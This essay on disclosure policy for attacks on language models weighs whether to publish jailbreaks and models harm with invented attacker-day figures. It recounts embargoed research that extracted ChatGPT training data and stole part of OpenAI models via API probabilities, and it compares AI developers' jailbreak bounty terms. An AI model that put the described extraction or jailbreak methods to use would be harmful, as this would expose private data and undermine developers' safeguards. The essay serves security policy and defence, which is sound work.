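The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general worry in 2011 with *Information Hazards*, a typology of the harms that knowledge can cause. Shevlane and Dafoe cite him on unintended harms, such as accidents and by-products. The main worry with a published attack is deliberate misuse, and how much harm it does depends on whether defenders can respond.

The usual case for disclosure assumes that defenders can fix the flaw once they know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why software suits disclosure so well. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and it spreads over the internet with little effort from users. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. By his own account, there was no simple and completely effective remedy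 short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to resemble the locks more than the software, but their main reason doesn't fully apply to jailbreaks. They were thinking of AI as a tool for attacking other people. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and the human habit of trusting a familiar voice is hard to patch. A jailbreak, by contrast, exploits a weakness in the AI product itself. A developer that hosts its own model can install a repair centrally, which by their account makes disclosure safer, but the developer may not have a repair that works.

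The evidence is mixed on whether developers can stop attacks they know about. Zou and colleagues say that in image recognition, developers almost never use the best defences against evasion, because they take too much computing, make the system less accurate and usually stop only a narrowly defined attack. Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how the security firm Radware made a simple change to revive an attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI had dealt with. Schneier draws the general conclusion in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

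These claims are compatible, since a developer may be able to block one class of attack and still have no defense against the next. Before publishing, a researcher needs to know whether the fix also stops easy variations on her attack, because readers will try those first.

People may need a warning most when an attack has no fix, provided they can stop relying on the product. Zou and colleagues themselves wondered whether such attacks should limit where people use language models. This argument for publishing is good for prompt injection, since the customer can disconnect the assistant from the company's email, but weak for jailbreaks, because the people whom a jailbroken model might help to harm are mostly not its users and cannot switch it off. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that telling users to decide for themselves does little for them if they have no good options.

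Publishing an attack is more dangerous when it transfers to other models, because the researcher may not be able to warn every affected developer. Zou and colleagues warned four companies, but their attack also worked on smaller open models such as Falcon and ChatGLM, and the paper mentions no warning to those models' developers. Supporters of publication can reply that a public paper reaches every developer, including those the researcher has never heard of, but it also reaches attackers on the same day. A coordinator could avoid this by passing the report privately to everyone affected, provided it knew whom to tell.

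A published attack can also take very little skill to reuse. Willison repeated the 2023 result by copying a prompt. For software, Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that intrusions stay fairly rare while only a description of a vulnerability is available and rise dramatically when someone releases a tool. A jailbreak prompt is already a tool when it is published, because anyone who can read it can use it. Browne and colleagues also found that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure, so it rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

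Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A finished prompt extends this zone to people with almost no skill, while a scientific insight without code mainly helps skilled people who were already close to finding it. Releasing a prompt therefore can't be defended on the grounds that a hostile government could have found it, because a great many other people could not have.

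Zou and colleagues argued that other jailbreaks were already in circulation, so publishing one more made little difference. But every researcher can make this argument, and the jailbreaks in circulation then come partly from researchers who have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude such considerations and have researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule is demanding, since researchers must hold back even when they are sure someone else will publish, but it stops them from using each other as an excuse.

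Knowing how often criminals reuse attacks that researchers have published would make much of this easier to settle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks. These cases are alarming and show that dangerous people want jailbreaks. They don't show how common such use is, or whether the jailbreaks came from published research, other criminals or the attackers' own experiments.

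Zou and colleagues warned Meta about their attack, but Meta could not repair the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. This looks like the clearest reason not to publish attacks on open-weight models, though the harm may be smaller than it looks because anyone able to train the safeguards away doesn't need a jailbreak. A jailbreak matters more to people who use a chatbot that another company has built on the open model, and that company can add a filter or switch models.

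### An invented example in attacker-days

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak for a chatbot that its developer hosts, and 20 attackers already know about it. If she publishes, 1,000 attackers will use it, but the developer will hurry and fix it in 5 days. If she tells only the developer, the fix will take 90 days, and the same 20 attackers will keep using the jailbreak until then. If she tells nobody, they will keep using it all year. An attacker-day is one attacker with a working jailbreak for one day.

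| What the researcher does | Attacker-days in a year if a complete fix exists | Attacker-days in a year if no fix exists |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | 1,000 × 365 = 365,000 |
| Tells nobody | 20 × 365 = 7,300 | 20 × 365 = 7,300 |
| Tells only the developer | 20 × 90 = 1,800 | 20 × 365 = 7,300 |

If a complete fix exists, telling the developer privately is easily the best course, and publishing is only slightly better than telling nobody. If the developer needed eight days for the fix instead of five, publication would result in 8,000 attacker-days, and silence would be better. The risk of private notice is that the developer might not act. If the fix took more than 250 days, the researcher would have done better to publish at once. Supporters of full disclosure have always made this argument about slow vendors, and on these numbers they are right about vendors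 that take that long.

The result also depends on there being 20 attackers, and in practice nobody can count them. If there were none, and nobody rediscovered the jailbreak, staying silent would do no harm. If there were 56 or more, publishing at once would be better than waiting 90 days for the fix. Rescorla and his critics were arguing about this same uncertainty.

The ranking changes far more if there is no fix. The total is then fifty times as high with publication as with silence. A fixed deadline barely helps, because if the researcher still publishes after 90 days, the total is 20 × 90 plus 1,000 × 275, or 276,800.

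A partial fix is more realistic for a language model. Suppose that it stops 95% of attackers and the remaining 5% find a way around it. Publishing at once then results in 23,000 attacker-days over the year, and publishing when the fix arrives after 90 days results in 15,550. Both are worse than telling nobody. If the researcher tells the developer and never publishes, the total is only 2,075. On these numbers, a fix would have to stop more than 98% of attackers for publishing on day 90 to be better than telling nobody. Coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication, which is hard to defend when the fix is incomplete.

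The model treats all attackers alike, although a thousand people who want a chatbot to be rude do less harm than one who wants help with a weapon. The 20 who found the jailbreak by themselves are probably more capable than the average newcomer, so the model probably understates the harm of staying silent. It also covers only one product for one year, which leaves out both the damage to other developers' models and any better defences that later come out of the research. Finally, it assumes that attackers give up when the developer fixes this jailbreak. If there are hundreds of others, many attackers will move on to another, and the benefits of both kinds of disclosure will be smaller than those in the table.

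### Between publishing everything and saying nothing

A researcher can release some parts of an attack and withhold others. Byrden (2004) raised this as an objection to Swire in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, noting that people who favour disclosure don't recommend publishing every detail. Shevlane and Dafoe list several things an AI researcher can release separately, from basic results and insights, through detailed results, code and datasets, to trained models and easy-to-use tools.

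The most cautious way to publish an attack is to withhold the prompts and report only which models were affected, for what kinds of request and how often, with a general description of the weakness. This tells the public most of what it needs to know while giving an unskilled attacker almost no help. But readers have to take the result on trust unless someone independent has seen the prompts. The protection also may not last, because publishing without code often leads other people to do the work that makes the attack easier, as Shevlane and Dafoe warn.

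Researchers can also publish the paper first and the code later. AI researchers argued about this kind of delay in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use to produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back part of the work was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also complained that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several.

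The students showed that two capable people could copy GPT-2, but not that most would-be propagandists could, and Shevlane and Dafoe are right to insist on considering the whole population of attackers instead of just the best. Gokaslan's complaint is stronger. A delay after a software bug is found gives the vendor time to write a patch, but with GPT-2 there was nothing to patch. Delaying publication of a jailbreak is worthwhile if the developer is working on a fix that will cover the code's output, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

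The remaining option is to give the full attack only to vetted researchers. A University of Washington team did something similar with Grover, a model it built to generate fake news so that people could study defences against it. The team published the code, but researchers at first had to email for the larger trained versions, which were released to everyone several months later. The same arrangement for a jailbreak would let independent researchers confirm the result and test defences while keeping the prompts off the internet. But each additional recipient could leak the attack, and someone has to do the vetting. An author who answers the emails personally will tend to favour people from recognised universities.

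Publishing a defence may require as much care as publishing an attack. When the Grover team used a detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as one reason not to make a detection system freely available, and a developer that has built a filter against a newly reported jailbreak has the same reason to keep it private.

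## Embargoes on data extraction and model stealing

In 2023 and 2024, two overlapping teams of researchers extracted secret information from companies' commercial language models. Each team told the companies privately, waited about 90 days and then published its method. Both embargoes went fairly smoothly, but for reasons that don't apply to many other attacks on AI.

### Training data from ChatGPT

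Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a simple kind of request that made ChatGPT stop answering like an assistant and reproduce passages from its training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, and they estimated that someone with more money could get about a gigabyte. They checked 15,000 outputs for memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found it in 16.9% of them.

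According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), Milad Nasr was working on another paper on 11 July 2023 when he noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely. The team didn't understand why until 31 July, when it matched long stretches of the output to a public dataset. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

The embargo offered limited protection because the trick was already public when it began. In early August several other researchers came across the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr's team at first, they didn't realise that the strange text was training data. OpenAI and the team kept that fact quiet for three months.

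OpenAI blocked the attack. 404 Media's reporters tried to repeat the result before publishing *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, and ChatGPT refused the request. The researchers' post doesn't describe what OpenAI changed, but it explains that this attack is easy to block because a developer can train the model to refuse that kind of request or filter it out before it reaches the model.

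The researchers point out that neither measure removes the cause, which is that ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training data and an unusual request could make it repeat some. The memorised text stays in the model, and a completely different request might extract it.

One of the team's experiments suggests how much memorized text could remain in a model after a block. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and checked whether it could finish them. ChatGPT finished only 3.5% of the passages, while a closely related OpenAI model that had not been turned into a chatbot finished 75%. Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had apparently made it less likely to recite the text but had not erased the text from the model. An engineer who tested ChatGPT only with ordinary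 requests would have thought the problem was small.

Nasr and colleagues believed it was safe to publish after 90 days. That is reasonable for the attack they demonstrated, though nobody could be nearly as confident about the next attack. They also had a good reason to publish without a complete fix, because they wanted to warn other companies against training models on private data without extreme safeguards, and those companies could act on the warning whatever OpenAI did.

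### The last layer of OpenAI's models

The second team, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), extracted information about the models themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they worked out the final layer of some OpenAI models from the probabilities that the company's programming interface (API) returned with its answers. The layer also reveals the model's width, the number of internal values it uses to represent a text at each step. Developers often keep such details from competitors and attackers. For less than $20, the team recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, and learned that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000.

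A blog post by the team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), explains that they thought of the method in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They had a working attack in November and notified companies in December. They wrote to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several popular services that were not, in case a variant worked there. Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out the same month. Anthropic was not vulnerable because its API had never offered one of the settings the attack relied on.

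Google and OpenAI both limited requests that let a user see the model's probabilities and also make chosen words more or less likely. According to Carlini and colleagues, having both options made the attack about ten times cheaper. The researchers had also devised slower versions that needed no probabilities, so the restriction made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it.

The companies could have removed the nudging option entirely, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as controlling what a model is allowed to write. A patch for an image viewer, by contrast, rarely takes a useful feature away from honest users. The less disruptive, partial defence seems sensible, since the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences from someone learning a single layer.

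Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They confirmed their figure with OpenAI and left it out of the paper. They published the widths of ada and babbage because OpenAI had already retired those models. According to their results table, they did not carry out the full extraction on the newer models, to protect the weights. They also deleted the data they had taken. Researchers who publish attacks more often describe the result and withhold the tools, but this team published the method and withheld a number, which did little harm to other researchers.

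### What made the embargoes workable

The researchers had few companies to notify, and each company hosted its own models, so it could protect all of its API's users with one change. As far as Nasr and colleagues knew, their attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model they had tested. The model-stealing attack needed a particular combination of API options, so the researchers could check which of the main providers offered it.

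They were also unusually well connected. Nine of the model-stealing paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. A student without such colleagues might have struggled to get permission to attack OpenAI's production models, or to find an engineer there willing to confirm the results. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a vendor would treat a stranger's report.

Both teams could easily tell whether their attacks had worked. Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as training data only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. They chose that threshold by checking news articles written after the large training datasets had been compiled. Excluding quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. If anything, the test was too strict, because when they searched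 the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150, whereas the automatic comparison had caught only 70. The model-stealing attack was even simpler to check, because OpenAI knew the true width of its models.

It was less clear whether the repairs were sufficient. OpenAI could quickly confirm that the demonstrated attack on ChatGPT no longer worked, but to confirm that ChatGPT would no longer reveal training data, it would have had to anticipate attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

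Both teams called 90 days the standard period, but they took it from software security and did not base it on how long an AI developer needs. Ninety days is generous for adding an API restriction or a filter, but probably too short for retraining a model to memorise less. Microsoft needed nearly five months to close EchoLeak. The period may have been most useful as a deadline. Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs around the time it ran out, which is consistent with the prospect of publication helping to prompt the changes, but two companies are too few to establish that.

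### Where an embargo protects little

Nasr and colleagues also extracted training data from models that anyone can download. In their tests of nine fully open models, between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output consisted of memorised passages. They sent early drafts to the creators of the public models they studied, including GPT-Neo, Falcon and LLaMA, but an embargo would have achieved almost nothing, because the creators could not change the copies people already had and the extraction method was already published. At best, a creator could take the findings into account when training the next model.

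Hosted models can have a similar problem when more than one company hosts them. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes one reporter's test of a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which apparently still showed the old behaviour. Microsoft may have fixed this soon afterwards, but the test shows that counting the developers affected by an attack can miss companies that serve the same model. OpenAI at least knew that Microsoft served its model, whereas the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know which products contain it.

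An embargo also does little about a weakness that all models share. Nasr's team reports that every model its members have studied memorised some training data. Their agreement with OpenAI covered one way of extracting that data from one model. Even if OpenAI dealt with that attack, every other developer would still have the underlying problem.

Probabilities returned by an API are a similar case. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 probability values from a single API call are enough to determine the numerical format in which a model computes its scores. Their method worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0, among others. The 2024 attack had also affected OpenAI and Google, and Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers. The format is a minor secret, but the finding shows that restricting one combination of options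 in 2024 did not stop the probabilities from revealing other facts about the models. A vendor could end leaks of this kind by not returning probabilities, but many customers want them.

Finally, an embargo is much less useful if somebody else is about to find the same thing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same API weakness at about the same time. Carlini's team gave this as a reason to publish, because malicious people were likely to find such a simple attack too. The Twitter posts of August 2023 were another case in which other people independently found at least part of what an embargo was keeping secret. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but in 2026 open-source maintainers began to report that it was happening to them constantly.

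### The 2026 dispute over bugs found with AI

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the public mailing list oss-security on 28 April 2026, Stanley (2026) asked whether embargoes still made sense for bugs found with large language models (LLMs). Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, including the cloud software OpenStack. He described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using LLMs. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat such a discovery, and to give up on secrecy for these bugs. The discussion concerned ordinary software, not attacks on AI models, but it cast doubt on the reasoning behind all embargoes.

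One of Stanley's two worries was that LLM companies train their models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks a public chatbot to help fix a secret bug might add the bug to its training data. Greg Dahlman replied that training a new model takes far longer than the lists' 14-day limit on embargoes, and that even 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main concern. Stanley told the list the next day that his colleagues put the delay at about six months, and that they said some business licences promise to keep one customer's data away from others. He wasn't sure that the companies would keep such promises, or that the delay would stay so long. Jacob Bachmeyer objected that criminals would have every reason to break into cloud services if maintainers routinely discussed secret bugs there. He thought maintainers should use only models that run on their own machines.

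The maintainers had better evidence for the other worry, rediscovery. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same bugs while the first report was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat bugs found with LLMs as publicly known, because criminals can use the same tools to find them.

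This evidence is anecdotal but hard to dismiss, because the people who handle the reports describe the same pattern. It doesn't directly measure the danger, because the duplicates came from people who reported what they found, and criminals don't file reports. As an illustration, if one finder in 20 were a criminal and two people found a bug during an embargo, the chance that at least one of them was a criminal would be 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With ten finders, it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the calculation shows why many honest duplicates should still worry a maintainer, and why a week of secrecy is safer than three months.

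Rescorla's argument for keeping quiet about software bugs depended on rediscovery being unlikely. If rediscovery is certain, his inequality favours disclosure whenever criminals can do any damage before the public learns of the bug. That is an argument against withholding a bug forever, but it doesn't settle whether to allow a few days for writing a fix.

Dahlman thought the others were treating very different discoveries alike. One researcher may find a bug by running a small model on a cheap desktop computer, while Anthropic may find another by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. It would be odd to call the second bug public. Some of Stanley's colleagues made the related point that LLM services are slow and expensive, and that people with enough time and money can find any vulnerability. Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, disagreed. He argued that a determined person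 can find the same bugs by running a small model several times, and that larger models are merely faster. They disagreed partly about facts that nobody on the list had measured. Dahlman is surely right that effort matters, but a maintainer who receives a report often can't tell how much went into it.

Secrecy also causes problems. Stanley's projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, and he described them as "bursting at the seams". Handling so many reports in private led to accidents that revealed bugs before the fixes were ready. If he made the reports public, many more people could help fix the bugs. Tarreau went further and said embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Renaud Allard replied that embargoes had always been a very poor idea.

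Dahlman doubted that publicity would help much. He thought LLMs had made bugs easier to find but not equally easy to fix, so maintainers who drop an embargo just interrupt their other work more often. An account called ROI AI, which posted from a sales address, argued that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure. It also questioned the claims about duplicates, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that overwhelmed maintainers had probably stopped answering invalid reports, and said he suspected he was debating a machine set up to promote a product.

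One of ROI AI's complaints matters whether a person or an AI wrote it. ROI AI said that OpenStack had made a serious bug public after ROI AI reported it, and that it would not have reported the bug had it known this would happen. Coordinated disclosure depends on finders choosing to tell the vendor. If immediate publication discourages some of them, maintainers will hear about fewer bugs, though losing a few reporters matters less to a project that receives several copies of each report.

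Tarreau and Yves-Alexis Perez also disagreed about how to release fixes. Tarreau had begun to remove unnecessary details from the notes on his code changes, so that users could get a fix before attackers noticed what it was for. Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from people who build products on the code. Kroah-Hartman replied that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act would eventually give them another source of information. Santiago Ruano Rincón pointed out that manufacturers' reporting duties would begin on 11 September 2026, well before the rest of the law. Kroah-Hartman expected few reports from manufacturers and predicted far more in December 2027, when, as he understood it, many open-source projects would have to report the security problems they had fixed.

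Stanley took a middle position. He decided to keep reminding his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and to be careful about using public LLM services for bugs that were still secret.

The Linux kernel project made a firmer decision. Reports to its private security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in the two years to March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Most of the reports were sound, but many were duplicates, and people writing to a private list can't see what others have sent. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed that any security bug found with more or less standard AI tools should be public. Tarreau (2026) mostly agreed in *Documentation*, a thread about the kernel's reporting rules, where he said he had seen up to three reports of the same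 bug within two days. But he wanted the rule to allow for the rare researcher whose skill had led the tool to a bug others would miss.

The rule on the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page leaves little room for Tarreau's exception. It tells anyone who used AI to identify a bug that "you must treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think otherwise. It also tells them not to publish a reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the bug), but to mention that they have one, which maintainers can request privately. Other researchers can then see that somebody has already reported the bug, while an attacker who reads the report still has to work out how to trigger it.

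For bugs that are not yet public, the kernel's developers prefer to release a fix as soon as they have one. They will delay it for up to seven days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or 14 in exceptional cases. Unlike the 90 days that OpenAI had for ChatGPT, this period begins once a robust fix exists. Its only purpose is to give companies time to test the fix and prepare to install it.

AI developers could not easily copy these rules. The kernel project can keep embargoes short because its developers can usually correct the faulty code quickly, but nobody could have removed the memorized data from ChatGPT in a week. Withholding the reproducer would not have helped much in 2023 either, because the attack on ChatGPT was so simple that anyone who read a clear description could have carried it out.

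## Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

The Linux kernel's rules specify where to report a bug and roughly how long it will be kept secret. Reporting a jailbreak is more complicated because, as of late 2026, the terms depend on which company made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak makes possible, and one company may have several sets of terms.

Suppose a researcher with no contacts in the industry finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to questions about biological weapons. It works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. She wants the companies to fix it and doesn't want to post it online. She would also like credit, perhaps some money, and the right to talk about it one day.

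### The ordinary bug bounties

She would probably start with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic has a public one on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes for many companies. Anthropic's May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks from the bounty, and the company asks people to email them to a separate address. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a second public bounty, for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It also excluded jailbreaks when OpenAI (2026) announced it.

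OpenAI's safety bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold is clear but rather high. An injection that works 40% of the time would not qualify, but an attacker who sends it to five people has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of hijacking at least one of their agents.

The researcher's jailbreak might still qualify as an exception, at the discretion of OpenAI's own staff. According to SecurityWeek, the rules cover design flaws that could lead to material harm, including ways around OpenAI's protections against abuse. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak for biological weapons is harmful enough, but she may not be able to name a discrete step that would fix it.

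### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for jailbreaks of this kind, through separate private programmes. To join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the researcher must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic then shows her the harmful biological questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer, and gives her permission to attack a copy of its latest model, with free access and the usual filters running. Each new universal jailbreak earns up to $35,000, more than twice the $15,000 Anthropic offered in an earlier bounty. Anthropic sets the amount at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

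Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal the questions, details of the filters, or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

OpenAI's terms are similar. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, used five questions and required the prompt to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing, doubled the reward to $50,000, and said that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The April NDA covered all prompts, completions, findings and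 communications. The April terms also reserved the full reward for the first success and left smaller awards to OpenAI's discretion, so someone who succeeded second could have received nothing and still been bound by the NDA.

The money itself is reasonable by the standards of conventional security. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for ordinary security bugs to $172,000, which includes bonuses and is for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT normally earns a base reward of up to $30,000, which is less than OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak.

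The bigger difference is what the finder may say afterwards. In late July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to find a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum. The flaw got them into some users' ChatGPT accounts, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rai writes in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that they reported it under OpenAI's bug bounty and OpenAI fixed it. In September, Hacktron published a detailed report of the break-in, and one of the three discussed it with journalists. Anyone who jailbroke GPT-5.6 that summer under the biology bounty would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish such a report or discuss the jailbreak with journalists.

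An NDA causes a more serious problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Read literally, Anthropic's terms forbid the researcher to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak she has submitted to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that the position is legally ambiguous, but few people would want to test it in court. She would be wise to write to all the other developers before signing anything.

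She can also report to Anthropic without joining the bounty. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, links to a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that researchers outside the bounties had no safe way to send such a jailbreak directly to developers, which seems too strong in Anthropic's case. But Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to pay, reply or fix the problem, and it sets no terms for publication there, so she would be relying on its goodwill.

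### The open channel for Fable 5

Her position would be quite different if the jailbreak had produced help with hacking instead of biology, and had worked on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, which it announced after the US government suspended the model, as Quartz (2026) reported. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, may publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

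| Programme | Who may submit | Reward | Who grades | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | Anthropic | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | OpenAI | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Anthropic | The finding, once the timing is agreed |

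Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the contrast between Anthropic's two programmes better than any difference in danger. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and it had faced no such pressure over biology. This plausibly explains why the cyber channel exists, but it explains the terms less well, because Anthropic was already offering very similar ones for ordinary security bugs. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated 16 months before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and leaves them free to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. People who work on cyber jailbreaks mostly come from computer security, where those terms are normal, and Anthropic may have carried them over.

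The security policy also requires researchers to keep a vulnerability secret until Anthropic gives them written notice, and it sets no deadline for that notice. By contrast, the teams that extracted data from commercial models in 2023 and 2024 could cite a 90-day deadline. Anthropic may have carried this rule over to the Fable 5 channel, in which case a researcher's right to publish depends on Anthropic agreeing to a date.

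### Google, Meta and xAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. These programmes deal with conventional problems such as stolen company data or access to other users' accounts.

Google doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot find out whether Google acted. A user can also fill in a form explaining why a response is illegal in their country, though Google warns that it may not act on it. Both tools are for complaints about one particular response, so neither gives the researcher in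 the example a place to explain a method that produces thousands of such responses.

Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, that is not a reason to stop collecting reports. A developer that needs two years to fix a weakness has more reason to learn about it early, and can filter or monitor for known attacks in the meantime. Slow repairs are a better argument against promising reporters a fix within 90 days.

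xAI directs reports of problems with its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several extremely harmful responses. One showed, in redacted form, that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else. This is one report to one company, and xAI could have fixed the problem without telling him. But he had no way of knowing, and the sensible next step for a reporter in that position is unclear. A software researcher whom a vendor ignores can usually publish in the end, which would be reckless with a working jailbreak for chemical weapons.

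Outside ratings do not help much in comparing the companies on this point. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, considered disclosure and bug bounties in its Summer 2026 index. For risk assessment, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Google has no bounty for jailbreaks, but other things covered by the grade evidently outweighed this.

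### How far the secrecy can be justified

The developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A jailbreak prompt for biological weapons is dangerous as long as it works, and the answers it produces remain dangerous after the developer blocks it. The test questions need protecting too, since they show what Anthropic and OpenAI consider worth asking, and a participant who knew them in advance could prepare a prompt for those questions alone. Keeping resolved jailbreaks secret is also defensible, because a small change sometimes revives a blocked attack.

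These reasons justify withholding prompts, answers and details of the filters. It is much harder to justify forbidding a researcher from saying, a year after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak in a named model and that the developer took four months to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that current agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They want NDAs to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and publish a general account once it is fixed. The Fable 5 channel suggests that Anthropic could accept something like this, at least for cyber jailbreaks.

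Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to developers grading the reports themselves. A company that advertises how well its safeguards withstand attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor, and they say that a finding in the top category at one company may hardly interest another. They want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include these decisions. A common scale for cyber jailbreaks is under development, but biology has no equivalent that all the developers use.

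Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may leave reports unanswered because they fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. As evidence that companies care about liability, they mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about lawsuits, but not that any developer has ignored a report for that reason, and OpenAI is one of the two companies that pay for reports.

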